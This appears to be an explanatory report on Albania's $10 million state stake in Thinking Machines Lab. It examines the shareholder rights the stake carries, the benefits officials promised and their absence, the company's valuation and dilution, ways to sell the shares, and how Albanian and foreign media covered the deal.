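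### What have other states received for their money?

Several richer states have bought much larger stakes in frontier labs, usually through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings. The labs' announcements typically give the size of the whole funding round but not what each fund paid.

| State investors | Company | Date | Disclosed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi), Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 | Part of a $6 billion round |
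| GIC (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | Part of a $13 billion round |
| GIC and Temasek (Singapore), MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | February 2026 | Part of a $30 billion round |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion |

None of these announcements mentions a board seat for a state investor, even though GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round. Earlier, in March 2024, a company owned by Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, agreed to buy Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX for about $500 million. That was 50 times what Albania would spend a year later, but the shares carried no voting rights.

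Some Gulf states gained access to technology through separate agreements. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a partnership with xAI in November 2025 to build a data centre of more than 500 megawatts and make Grok models available across the kingdom. It bought its $3 billion of shares three months later. The United Arab Emirates also agreed in May 2025 to host a large data centre for OpenAI. Both countries could offer the land, electricity and money for computing that AI companies badly need.

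Nvidia likewise has influence over Murati's company because she needs its chips and future investment, regardless of its voting power. In March 2026, the company announced that it would use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems and work with Nvidia to design systems for training and running models (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). Nvidia made "a significant investment" at the same time. By September, Nvidia was in talks to provide about half of a $5 billion to $6 billion funding round, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026).

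Investors can gain influence from the prospect that they will invest more. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that Gulf investors could gain soft power through an implied promise to invest in future rounds. Albania can hardly make such a promise. It had to amend its national budget to find $10 million, which the company could easily replace.

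### Could Albania influence the company?

Albania's shares give it no practical power over safety decisions. It can't delay a model's release, require a safety test or stop the company from publishing a model's weights. It might not learn about such a decision before the public does.

The stake may give Albania a modest right to information about the company's public purpose. Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, probably incorporated in Delaware, as most American start-ups are. Delaware requires these companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have pursued their stated purpose. Albania should receive this report if it owns its shares directly.

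Delaware also lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation that neglects its purpose, but only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. Albania would need partners with 23 times its own holding. If the company lists on a major stock exchange, the threshold becomes 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of them, whichever is less, so Albania might qualify on its own. A suit would still be hard to win, because the law gives directors a lot of freedom to balance profit against the public purpose.

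The stake gives Albania no control over the company's products. The government could ask for better Albanian-language models or a pilot project in Tirana, but Murati would have no duty to agree. An ordinary contract would be more useful, because it could specify what the company has to deliver and when. Albania could sign one without owning any shares.

On public policy, the stake could influence Albania more than it influences the company. The government can regulate how companies use AI in Albania, and it now has a small financial interest in the success of Thinking Machines Lab. If it later bought AI services from the company, competitors could reasonably ask whether the choice was fair. The financial incentive from a 0.08% stake is tiny, but the prime minister's public enthusiasm for Murati could raise the same doubt.

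That personal relationship is also Albania's best chance of being heard. Rama could call Murati before Albania owned any shares, and he had already arranged a partnership with OpenAI that way. The investment may make her more willing to take his calls, but it gives him no power to insist on anything. A future prime minister might not have the same access.

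## Why did the government want a stake, and did the promised benefits come?

The government mainly wanted a profit. It also hoped for a better reputation among investors and practical help from Murati's company. By November 2026 the company's reported valuation was well above the one at which Albania had invested, but there was no public record of an office, pilot project, training scheme or research link in Albania. A company does not have to provide any of these to its shareholders, and the government never announced a separate agreement requiring them.

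### The reasons officials gave

When Rama announced the investment on 15 April 2025, he argued that the state should own part of some businesses and share in their profits instead of only supporting them with money, The Recursive reported. Albania normally supports start-ups with grants, which the state recovers only through taxes if the business does well. As a shareholder, the state keeps part of any gain but can also lose everything it paid, a risk Rama did not mention in the remarks the press quoted.

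In its request for the money, the economy ministry argued that the investment would bring economic returns and also improve Albania's standing in the technology world, according to Atlantiku. In an explanatory report quoted by The Recursive, the government called the partnership "a powerful signal that Albania is ready to support and develop groundbreaking technologies" and predicted that it would attract more foreign investment. Western Balkans Info Hub reported a more ambitious aim, to make Albania a hub for AI research and development.

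Finance Minister Malaj gave the fullest list of reasons in his committee speech of 3 June, which A2 CNN printed. He spent much of it on the company's prospects. He thought its value could eventually exceed $50 billion and that Apple, Amazon, Meta or Nvidia might buy it for its staff or intellectual property. High returns could then pay for new technology projects in Albania. He also hoped Murati's success would encourage young Albanians who had just started their own companies.

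Malaj covered the practical benefits in two sentences near the end of his speech. He said the connection could let Albanian talent work with one of the world's most advanced AI centres, which could lead to knowledge transfer, pilot projects, educational initiatives and support for start-ups. He described these as possibilities rather than promises, gave no date or budget for any of them, and did not mention an agreement with the company. But they let him present the purchase as more than a financial investment, and he asked the committee to see it as "a strategic opportunity to build Albania's technological future".

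If the company reached the $50 billion valuation Malaj forecast without issuing more shares, Albania's $10 million stake would grow to about $42 million. The $32 million gain would fund the country's start-up grants for almost five years at their 2026 level of €6 million a year. But it would equal only about 0.3% of what the Albanian state spent in 2025, so even that success would hardly change the public finances. The forecast looks reasonable so far, since the company was seeking a $40 billion valuation in November 2026, according to Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026).

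The financial and practical aims also partly conflict. Albania makes its profit when it sells the shares. If Meta bought the company, for example, Albania would receive cash but lose its link to an independent laboratory run by Murati, which was supposed to bring the other benefits.

### Rama's wider programme

The purchase was one of several projects that Rama hoped would help Albania catch up with richer countries. In an autumn 2025 discussion with start-ups, published by the Albanian Government, he said that countries like his had been "doomed to remain far behind" when progress was gradual, and that AI now let them skip stages. Murati's involvement is documented in only one of these projects, the 2023 arrangement with OpenAI to speed up work on EU law.

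In *The Unexpected AI Unicorn in Europe*, an opinion piece for the College of Europe, Kokalari and Yeung write that the government signed a formal agreement with Murati on this work. Specialists from OpenAI and Albania's national IT agency then formed a joint team to deal with more than 280,000 pages of legislation. According to an Albanian Government transcript, Rama later told a meeting of start-ups that translating EU law had taken Croatia seven years and that Albania's system would finish in five or six months.

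*Strategjia Kombëtare e IA-së 2030*, the Albanian government's draft national AI strategy written after mid-2025, puts the accuracy of the translations at over 97% but does not explain how officials measured it. It also says that human experts remain irreplaceable. Silvio Gonzato, the EU's ambassador to Albania, had similarly said that the work would "still need a lot of human factor", as quoted by Kokalari and Yeung.

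Albania's use of AI for EU law does not explain why it needed shares in Thinking Machines Lab. The Recursive linked the investment to Albania's EU ambitions because Rama had pointed out that AI was already helping with this work. But Albania had started the work with OpenAI, which now competes with Thinking Machines. The stake gave the government no better access to OpenAI's models and no help with the system it had already built.

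Diella, the best-known part of the programme, has no documented connection with Murati. The government created it with Microsoft as a virtual assistant for e-Albania, the state's website for public services. In September 2025 Rama gave it the title of minister, and its avatar spoke in parliament for three minutes. Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that the government presented it as a tool against corruption in public spending, while the opposition suspected it was a way to hide corruption but did not explain how.

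The AI minister's title is largely symbolic. Rama said in the autumn discussion that the minister "will not make decisions for us" and would process data for officials, who would remain responsible. Microsoft is also the partner for a planned public procurement system, which Rama hoped to have ready by the end of 2026. The AI would run the tender, a commission would certify the result, and officials would still sign the contracts.

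The programme also includes the Durana technology park, which offers favourable taxes to companies that develop technology there. In 2025 Rama promised a second site with similar incentives in the centre of Vlorë, Murati's home town. There is no public record of Murati taking part in either project.

Rama also applied the idea of the state as a shareholder outside technology. In late June 2025, three weeks after parliament approved the money for Thinking Machines Lab, the government registered a company called Albanian State Development & Real Estate. Through it, the state would become part-owner of a luxury resort development, valued at $1.4 billion, that Jared Kushner, the son-in-law of Donald Trump, was leading. According to Bloomberg's *Albania Takes Stake in Jared Kushner’s $1.4 Billion Tourism Plan* (2025), the company would give the government a say in how the resort is developed and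 run and in how its proceeds are used.

The Albanian government has more bargaining power in the resort deal than it had with Thinking Machines Lab, because a resort on the Albanian coast needs Albanian land and permits. Thinking Machines Lab needed only money, and other investors were supplying 99.5% of it. Murati has no known role in the resort.

### What happened to the practical benefits?

None of the practical benefits that Malaj described had left a public trace by December 2026.

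No public record shows Thinking Machines Lab opening an office or laboratory in Albania, or renting space in either technology park. The budget decree did not require the company to do so, as it allocated the money only for participation in the start-up (Albanian Government, 2025). The "MachineLab" that the economy ministry reported was most likely the share purchase itself. The government separately plans to build an "AI factory", where the national IT agency would develop AI tools for ministries, and a high-performance computing centre. Its draft strategy does not give Thinking Machines Lab a role in either.

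No pilot project with the company has become public. At first the company had nothing to test, but in October 2025 it released Tinker, a fine-tuning service that would have suited a small pilot well. Officials complain in the strategy that data for training AI in Albanian are scarce, and the national IT agency could have used Tinker to see how much the texts the agency had would improve an existing model. The government did plan pilots elsewhere, including one in which the agency and the agriculture ministry would use weather and satellite data to predict harvests.

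There is also no public record of a course, scholarship or internship at Thinking Machines Lab for Albanians. The government instead arranged for Apolitical, an online learning platform for civil servants, to train 500 officials and 100 senior managers in AI. It also planned to open a branch of École 42, a French programming school, in the Pyramid, a landmark building in Tirana.

The draft strategy contains the clearest evidence that the government was not using the stake to bring in knowledge. It lists a shortage of AI specialists among Albania's main weaknesses and notes that most of the country's advanced expertise is abroad. It describes the diaspora, including its prominent figures in AI, as an extraordinary but untapped resource, and proposes using it through professional networks, mentoring, joint ventures and an online platform connecting experts abroad with projects in Albania. It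 mentions neither Murati nor her company, although the government had budgeted $10 million for a stake in the company only months earlier.

This omission may have happened because the national IT agency, which published the strategy, did not coordinate with the economy ministry, which handled the investment. If so, nobody had given the agency responsible for the government's AI projects a plan for working with Thinking Machines Lab.

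Support for start-ups has grown, though apparently without Murati's company. At a grant ceremony in 2026, Rama said the state's programme had financed 15 start-ups from the diaspora and had 38 mentors, most of them Albanian professionals living abroad. In the speech, published by the Albanian Government, he did not count Murati or any of her staff among the mentors. The programme shows that Albania could get help from its diaspora without buying shares in a company.

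Murati has made no known public comment about Albania as a shareholder. The only remark on the subject attributed to her is the "absolutely" that Rama says she gave. There is also no public record of her visiting Albania in connection with the investment, and Atlantiku reported that she was absent when Vlorë made her an honorary citizen.

Murati's silence is weak evidence that she doesn't value the connection, because she rarely speaks in public. Her June 2026 talk about her company was her first major public appearance in about 18 months, according to Zëri's *Pas largimit nga OpenAI, Mira Murati zbulon projektin sekret* (2026). The company's silence matters more for Albania's reputation, because foreign investors could hardly take the stake as a signal if they never heard of it.

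No investor has publicly cited the stake as a reason to put money into Albania, but this is weak evidence because companies rarely explain their decisions in such detail. The lack of any record of an office, a pilot or a training scheme is much stronger evidence that the promised benefits did not come. Rama regularly promotes Albania's technology projects in speeches and would have had strong reason to announce one with Murati. The company and Albanian officials may have had some private contact, but that would fall well short of what Malaj described.

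If the government wanted attention, its AI minister, Diella, was far more effective than the stake, which the company did not advertise. Rama said in autumn 2025 that he was receiving five or six requests a day from around the world to talk about Diella, and that the international media had never been interested in any of his human ministers. This publicity may not persuade anyone to invest, though, particularly since much of the debate was about whether an AI minister was a good idea.

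### What did Rama say about the stake in 2026?

By 2026 Rama was presenting the stake as a precedent. At the grant ceremony, held after that year's June budget decree, he said no Albanian government had done such a thing before. He said the state should now do the same for Albanian start-ups that had survived their early stage and needed more money than a grant could provide.

Rama proposed special funds in which the government would invest together with businesses, financial institutions or Albania's foreign partners. He said the law already provided for such funds, and he expected the first to be available in 2027. The grants would continue alongside them. The government had doubled the grant budget that year from €3 million to €6 million because it had received so many good applications, and Rama wanted the budget to reach €20 million a year by 2030.

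In the speech, Rama spoke of Albania's participation as something that had already happened, which slightly strengthens the indirect evidence that the purchase went through. He did not claim that any of the benefits Malaj had listed had arrived. He was speaking to founders of young Albanian companies, the obvious audience for news of a mentoring scheme or a pilot with Thinking Machines Lab, but he told them only that Albania had helped to finance the company.

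The deal set a limited precedent by showing that parliament and the cabinet are willing to let the state own part of a start-up. The officials involved may have learned something about the paperwork, but they did not have to learn how to choose a good investment. Rama picked the company because he knew its founder, and Andreessen Horowitz negotiated the main terms.

A fund for Albanian start-ups would have to compare dozens of unknown companies, agree on a price with each and later decide which deserved more money. The Albanian Investment Corporation would be a risky choice to manage it, given its poor audit in 2025. The private partners Rama wants would therefore contribute more than money, because they would have a strong reason to reject bad companies if they invested their own capital on the same terms as the state.

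### Which aims could the shares serve?

A 0.08% stake could serve some of the government's aims without any further agreement, but most of the practical aims depended on more than the stake itself.

| Aim | What the shares could contribute | What else Albania needed |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.08% of the company's value, before dilution | A chance to sell at a good price |
| Reputation | A reason for one announcement | Public recognition from the company or other investors |
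| Encouraging young entrepreneurs | Very little, since Murati was already famous in Albania | Money and advice for their own companies |
| A model for state funds | Experience of approving and holding such shares | Skilled managers and private partners |
| Pilots, training and joint research | Perhaps some goodwill | A contract with specific tasks and dates |
| A hub for AI research | Almost nothing | Researchers, computing power and companies in Albania |

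Of the government's aims, profit best suited a small stake, because each share earns the same return however few an investor owns. Pilot projects and training required a contract instead.

Albania's experience with OpenAI is the best argument for a separate agreement. The 2023 arrangement produced a joint technical team and a defined task, and there is no indication that Albania bought OpenAI shares to get it. Murati was on OpenAI's side of that deal, so she and Rama knew that this kind of cooperation was possible.

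The government could have asked for something similar in April 2025, before it committed its money. It had too little bargaining power to demand a research centre, but a few internships, free use of Tinker for the national IT agency, or a yearly lecture at an Albanian university would have cost the company very little. Murati had reportedly agreed to Rama's proposal at once and may well have agreed to these too. There is no public record that the government asked.

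In the government's defence, Malaj spoke of long-term benefits and set no deadline, and about a year and a half is a short time to judge them. Building a research hub takes many years, and the company spent much of this period trying to release its first products. It also lost several employees to competitors such as Meta and OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), so Albania was probably not a high priority. The short time is a weaker excuse for the lack of smaller projects, since an internship or a test of Tinker would take only months to arrange. The government could still propose one, and the company now has products that it lacked in 2025.

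## What has the stake been worth since 2025?

Albania's $10 million stake would be worth about $33 million at a valuation of $40 billion, the figure for a funding round that the press expected Thinking Machines Lab to complete in November 2026. By early December no report had confirmed that the round had closed, so the last confirmed valuation is still the $12 billion of July 2025, at which the stake is worth what Albania paid. There is no record of Albania selling any shares, so any gain is still on paper.

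### The company's valuation since July 2025

| Date | Event | Reported valuation | Value of Albania's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Seed round closes | $12 billion, including new money | $10 million |
| November 2025 | Talks to raise up to $5 billion, which later fail | At least $50 billion | $38–42 million |
| March 2026 | Nvidia invests | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| September 2026 | Talks to raise $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion, before new money | $33 million |
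| November 2026 | $5 billion round reportedly about to close | $40 billion, before new money | $33 million |

*The last column assumes that no other share issues have diluted Albania's stake. The range for November 2025 allows for either reading of the $50 billion, with or without the new money.*

Tinker, the fine-tuning service released in October 2025, gave investors something to value besides Murati's staff. According to Sacra, customers supply the data and write the training code, while the company runs the computation on its own machines and charges for use. By September 2026 the company had at least a few hundred million dollars in annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year), according to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) gives a lower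 estimate of more than $100 million. Nobody outside the company had audited its revenue.

The Next Web calculates that $40 billion is roughly 80 to 400 times the company's annual revenue. Investors would pay that much only if they expected revenue to grow very quickly. If annual revenue were $500 million and investors paid only 20 times that, the company would be worth $10 billion, and Albania would have a small loss.

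A month after releasing Tinker, the company was trying to raise up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. Those talks failed, partly because senior people were leaving. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, left during a company-wide meeting, and OpenAI announced within the hour that it had rehired him. Luke Metz, another co-founder, also went to OpenAI. About a third of the original team had left by May, Realiteti reported, citing Business Insider. Lilian Weng stepped down in July over her health, and OpenAI rehired her two days later.

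The departures threatened the value of the shares because the team was most of what investors had bought in 2025. As Meta and OpenAI hired researchers directly, it also became less likely that a large company would buy the whole business for its staff. But John Schulman, the chief scientist, stayed, and the company recruited Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, to run its technical work. If investors do pay the $40 billion price, they presumably think the company can manage without the people it lost.

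Thinking Machines Lab did not say how much Nvidia invested in March 2026. At the same time, Thinking Machines agreed to deploy a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Industry executives cited in a news report reposted by LexisNexis say that a gigawatt of computing power can cost around $50 billion, 25 times what the company raised in its seed round. The company may not pay all of this itself, since AI companies often rent computing power or borrow to buy it. But it will probably have to sell many more shares, and each sale will reduce Albania's percentage.

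### Inkling

The company released Inkling, its first AI model, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 41 billion at a time, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). It handles text, images and audio, and anyone can download its weights. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reported that the company had built the model for businesses to fine-tune and admitted it was not the best available.

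The company earns nothing when someone downloads Inkling. The model can raise the value of Albania's shares only indirectly, by bringing customers to Tinker or if investors see it as evidence that the company can train good models.

The company's business also relies heavily on Chinese models. Tinker's customers can fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, among others. Tinker brings in money whichever model a customer chooses, which gives the company some protection. But Chinese developers give away models that compete with Inkling, so customers have little reason to choose Inkling unless it works better for them or they want to avoid Chinese models.

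The company made clear progress with its next generation of models. On 5 November 2026, four days before Realiteti reported on the funding round, it released Inkling 2 Small. The model scored 31 on an index that combines many tests, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, a compact version of the first model from July. The company planned to release the new model's weights the following week, after outside safety tests. It would then be the best open-weights model from outside China, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

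Chinese models were still ahead on several tests. Thinking Machines Lab's own *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 25.4% on the coding test FrontierCode, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 28.5%. Inkling 2 Small also cost almost six times as much to run on the index as Inkling-Small. Still, the new model is good evidence that the company could improve its models after losing so many founders.

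### Has the $40 billion round closed?

There is no sign that the round closed. Realiteti reported on 9 November that the company was close to securing $5 billion in a round led by the venture firm Accel, and InfoShqip expected it to close that week. Four weeks later, neither the company nor its investors had announced it. Large rounds are often late, so the lack of an announcement does not mean that the deal failed, though the company's previous attempt at a big round did fail. Sacra's profile, updated in November, still lists the $12 billion valuation, but this is only weak evidence that the round did not close, because such profiles can be slow to change.

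The $40 billion valuation almost certainly excludes the new investment. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported a valuation of at least $40 billion "before the investment". According to Realiteti, Business Insider's sources gave the same pre-investment figure in November and put the valuation after the investment at about $45 billion.

One of The Information's reporters explained that the September details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been describing the talks to its own investors. The firm was well placed to know the terms, but it also led the seed round, so a higher valuation makes its own results look better.

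Press accounts differ on how much the price has risen. PYMNTS calls it a fourfold increase, comparing $40 billion with the $10 billion valuation before the seed round. The Next Web calls it more than threefold, starting from the $12 billion valuation after the round. The second comparison is right for Albania because the $12 billion includes the shares it bought in the seed round, so its $10 million stake has grown to 3.3 times its original value.

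### What does dilution do to the stake?

Dilution reduces Albania's percentage of the company but does not necessarily make its shares less valuable. If the company is divided into 1,200 equal parts, Albania owns one. At a valuation of $40 billion, each part is worth $33.3 million. New investors who pay $5 billion at that price receive 150 new parts. The company then has 1,350 parts and is worth $45 billion, because it now holds the $5 billion in cash. Albania's percentage falls from 0.083% to 0.074%, but its part is still worth $33.3 million.

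If the $40 billion included the new money, the original 1,200 parts would be worth $35 billion, and Albania's one part would be worth $29.2 million.

Nvidia's investment in March lowers both figures. If Thinking Machines took the money in the usual way, it issued new shares to Nvidia, so Albania probably owned less than 0.083% even before the November round. Nobody outside the deal knows how much less. The table shows what the stake would be worth if Nvidia had received 5% or 10% of the company.

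| Nvidia's percentage from March 2026 | $40 billion before new money | $40 billion including new money |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $33.3 million | $29.2 million |
| 5% | $31.7 million | $27.7 million |
| 10% | $30.0 million | $26.3 million |

Nvidia's money may have made the company more valuable, which would have benefited Albania. But the $40 billion price already includes any such increase, so at that price, issuing more shares makes each existing owner's stake worth less.

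Shares for employees have a similar effect. Start-ups normally set some aside in advance, but a company competing with Meta for researchers may need to create more. Employees usually earn their shares over about four years and give up any they haven't yet earned if they leave early. Founders who left within a year or so may therefore have returned a lot of shares, although the company probably needed them to recruit replacements.

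Even $33.3 million may be somewhat too high. A start-up's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, as if they were all identical. New investors often negotiate better protection than earlier ones have, which makes their shares worth more than Albania's.

### What if the company is sold at a loss?

The new round would weaken Albania's protection if the company later sold for a low price. Investors' liquidation preferences, their rights to get their money back, would total $7 billion instead of $2 billion, plus whatever Nvidia paid in March. The effect on Albania depends largely on whether the new investors share equally with the seed investors or are repaid first.

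| Sale price | No preferences | Seed and new investors rank equally | New investors come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | $2.6 million | $5.0 million | $0 |
| $6 billion | $4.4 million | $8.6 million | $5.0 million |
| $17 billion | $12.6 million | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| $45 billion | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |

*Albania's proceeds, if new investors pay $5 billion at $40 billion and can choose between a refund and a percentage of the sale, as the seed investors can. The figures leave out debts and Nvidia's investment in March.*

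If the company sold for $3.5 billion, half of what the two rounds would have raised, a preference ranking equally with the new investors' would almost double Albania's proceeds. If the new investors were paid first, they would receive the full amount and Albania would get nothing.

The third row shows that preferences can also hurt Albania when the company sells for more than its seed valuation. In a $17 billion sale, the new investors would take back their $5 billion because their percentage of the sale would be worth less. The remaining $12 billion would be just enough to return Albania's $10 million. The new round would therefore raise Albania's break-even sale price from $12 billion to $17 billion.

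### How could Albania turn the stake into cash?

Albania would probably have to wait for one of three events.

- **A stock market listing.** This would be the simplest way, because Albania's roughly 35,000 shares would be easy to sell on an exchange. Existing shareholders usually have to wait about six months after a listing, so Albania would receive the later price, which could be much lower.
- **A sale of the whole company.** The buyer would pay Albania in cash or in its own shares. Murati would have the decisive say.
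- **A private sale of Albania's shares.** This could happen soonest, but the company may be able to block it, and buyers often want a discount on shares that are hard to resell. At 20% below the $40 billion price, Albania would receive about $26.7 million.

Companies sometimes also let existing shareholders sell to new investors during a funding round. Albania would then not have to find its own buyer, but no report of the November round mentions such an offer.

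Albania could recover its full $10 million by selling 30% of its shares at the $40 billion price. Each share is worth about $945 at that price, compared with the $283 that most seed investors paid. The government could then keep the rest without risking its original money. This would be sensible for a small country with such a risky investment, though it would give up part of any later gain. The budget decree does not set a price or date for selling, so the government would have to decide.

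### How much would reach the state budget?

The state paid in lek and will be repaid in dollars, so its profit also depends on the exchange rate. The economy ministry budgeted 867.2 million lek for the stake. At the average rate for 2025, 86.80 lek to the dollar, selling the stake for $33.3 million would bring in about 2,893 million lek, a gain of 2,026 million. If the dollar fell to 80 lek, the same sale would bring in 2,667 million, a gain of 1,800 million. At that rate, Albania would lose 67 million lek if it sold the stake for the $10 million it paid.

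The Albanian Investment Corporation would then take its undisclosed share of the profit. If that share were 10%, the corporation would keep about 203 million lek at the 2025 exchange rate, leaving 2,691 million lek for the budget.

The government should also decide whether to measure the profit in dollars or lek. If Albania sold the shares for $10.5 million when the dollar was worth 80 lek, it would make a profit of $500,000 but a loss of 27 million lek. If the profit were measured in dollars, the Corporation could claim a reward for a sale that had cost the budget money.

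These sums are small for a state, even a poor one. The government spent about 2.2 billion lek a day in 2025, so the paper gain of 2.026 billion lek would pay for about 22 hours of public spending. It equals roughly 840 lek, or just under $10, per resident. A tenfold return would bring in $100 million, or 8.7 billion lek, which is about 1% of a year's spending.

The gain would matter much more to a small programme. At 2025 exchange rates, $23 million is about €21 million, slightly more than the €20 million a year that Rama wants for start-up grants by 2030. It would cover those grants for only one year, and the government has not publicly committed to spending the money that way.

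### Was the finance minister's forecast right?

Malaj's June 2025 forecast that the company's value could exceed $50 billion has held up well so far. The company was seeking that valuation within six months, although investors would not agree to it. The November 2026 round would value it at about $45 billion, and it would then need to grow by another 11% to reach $50 billion.

At a $50 billion valuation, Albania's stake would be worth less than Malaj's audience might have assumed. Its original percentage would be worth $42 million, but dilution from the $5 billion round would reduce that to $37 million, or to about $35 million if Nvidia also received 5% of the company in March.

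A tenfold return would require a valuation of about $135 billion, even if the company issued no more shares after the November round. If it issued new shares to pay for computing power and this cut Albania's percentage by another quarter, the required valuation would rise to $180 billion, 15 times the valuation at which Albania invested.

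## How was the purchase received in Albania and abroad?

The purchase caused little public debate. Albanian media celebrated Murati but seldom examined the state's investment, and no named opposition politician, economist or technology founder is known to have criticised it. Foreign media focused mainly on the size of the funding round. The most serious objection is that a poor country had better uses for $10 million. This is persuasive if the alternative was supporting start-ups, because the stake cost almost three times as much as that year's entire start-up grant scheme. It is less persuasive if the alternative was a large public service such as health care, where the money would have made little difference.

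### What did the opposition say?

Press reports do not show whether the opposition objected to the purchase in parliament. When Malaj defended the plan before the economy committee on 3 June 2025, A2 CNN published his whole speech but no reply from any other member.

When the full parliament met two days later, A2 CNN reported clashes between majority and opposition deputies. The channel did not link them to the stake, and the agenda included a dozen laws, decrees and international agreements. The vote count does not show whether the stake was contested either, because 71 deputies approved it and the same number approved a security agreement with Ukraine, decrees on passports and identity cards, and a loan from Abu Dhabi. Only the minutes of the sitting could show whether anyone spoke against the investment.

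*Ditari Mujor Qershor 2025* (2025), the June newsletter of Albania's Ministry of Finance, gives only the government's side. It reports the vote together with three of the ministry's own bills and repeats Malaj's argument that the investment was more than a financial commitment.

### How did Albanian media cover it?

Albanian coverage of Murati was already admiring before the purchase. When the press still expected her company to be worth $9 billion, Euronews Albania's *$9 Billion* said in its headline that her "AI Revolution is Coming". In April 2025, Atlantiku responded to Rama's announcement by saying that Albania was "stepping onto the global tech stage".

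Two Albanian news sites published flattering articles credited to and named after the Associated Press, an American news agency. Politiko's *Associated Press*, from mid-June 2025, called the $10 million "a historic step for the country". Alfapress' *Associated Press* praised Murati for giving AI a purpose and "doing it well". This language is unusual for a news agency, so the sites may have heavily rewritten the original or credited the wrong source. Either way, readers could easily have believed that a respected foreign agency had endorsed the investment.

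The company's later successes brought more praise for Murati. On 16 July 2026 *Mira Murati rikthehet fuqishëm, modeli i saj i parë sfidon*, in Gazeta Shqip's lifestyle section, described the release of Inkling as her powerful comeback. The article also cited a less flattering detail from the Financial Times, that the company had based Inkling on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and refined it with data generated by another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

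In November 2026 at least nine Albanian-language outlets, including InfoShqip, Gazeta Tema and Report TV, reported that Thinking Machines Lab was seeking a $40 billion valuation. Their headlines called the company an AI giant and focused on the new round as another success for Murati, rather than on the large paper profit the Albanian state stood to make on its shares.

The business magazine Monitor and Reporter.al, the investigative site of the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), both look closely at public spending in Albania, but neither is known to have investigated the stake. There is also no sign that anyone pressed the government to publish the share agreement or to explain how much of the profit the Corporation would keep.

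### How did foreign media cover it?

The regional press treated the purchase as ordinary business news. The Recursive, which covers start-ups in central and eastern Europe, quoted Rama and the government's explanatory report at length but no critics. Western Balkans Info Hub summarised a report by the news service SeeNews on the committee's approval and added no comment.

Larger outlets focused on the funding round as a whole and gave Albania at most a brief mention. Bloomberg Law named three investors, but not Albania. Hinchliffe's Fortune article presented the round as a breakthrough for female founders. Even in neighbouring Kosovo, Periskopi's *How much is the company of Mira Murati now worth?* relayed a TechCrunch report and highlighted the large chipmakers and investment firms.

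Some foreign coverage was sceptical of the company's valuation rather than Albania's decision to invest. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati raises $2 billion for six-month-old AI startup* pointed out that the company had no public product or revenue and attributed the valuation to Murati's reputation. The article did not mention Albania, but its doubts also applied to Albania's investment.

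The best-known outside judgement of the stake itself came a year later, in a newsletter of 17 July 2026, when the Kosovar writer Çelik Nimani called it "a bet, not a trophy". The description fits the shares, which could still become worthless or make a large profit. But the government had partly wanted prestige from the purchase, and most foreign readers of news about the funding round would not have learned that Albania was involved.

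### Why was there so little criticism?

The small size of the sum does not fully explain the silence, because a payment less than half as large caused an uproar the following year. *Critics Slam Albania’s Emergency Bailout of Kanye West Concert* (Çela, 2026) reported that the government had approved 400 million lek, about $4.9 million, from state reserves to help finance a concert in Tirana by the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West. Critics accused Rama of using the concert to distract the public from weeks of anti-government protests.

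Ye's concert was easier to criticise than the investment. Ye is controversial, the money was for a single evening, and the protests meant Rama's critics were already organised. Murati is probably the most admired Albanian in the technology industry, and criticism of an investment in her company could easily have looked like an attack on her. The state also received, or at least expected to receive, an asset that might gain value.

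In June 2025 the opposition was also busy disputing the results of the May election. On 16 June, Politiko's headlines included a recount in four districts and a claim that someone had stolen two of the Democratic Party's seats in Shkodra. A budget change worth 0.12% of public spending was unlikely to get as much attention.

Economists have criticised how the government spends money in general. In Balkanweb's *Investigative show Vetting*, the fiscal expert Eduart Gjokutaj said that political decisions influenced budget planning more than economic decisions or the public interest did. His criticism could apply to the stake, since the purchase began with a conversation between Rama and Murati, but he was discussing a different project and should not be counted as an opponent of this one.

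### What else could the money have bought?

The fairest comparison for the stake is with grants for Albanian start-ups, because the government justified both as support for innovation. The Albanian government's *Thirrja për mbështetjen e kompanive startup dhe lehtësuesit e start up-eve* (2024) set aside 300 million lek in total for the 2025 grants. The cabinet originally budgeted 1 billion lek for the stake, more than three times as much. The table uses the 867.2 million lek left after the June cut.

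| Alternative | Official figure | What 867.2 million lek would cover |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 start-up grant scheme | 300 million lek | 2.9 years of the scheme |
| Grants for developing an idea | Up to 1.5 million lek each | 578 grants |
| Grants for testing a product | Up to 4.5 million lek each | 192 grants |
| Grants for expanding a business | Up to 9 million lek each | 96 grants |
| Investment grants for farms in 2025 | Up to 537.8 million lek | 1.6 times the year's funding |
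| Families receiving economic aid | 62,000 families | About 14,000 lek ($160) each |
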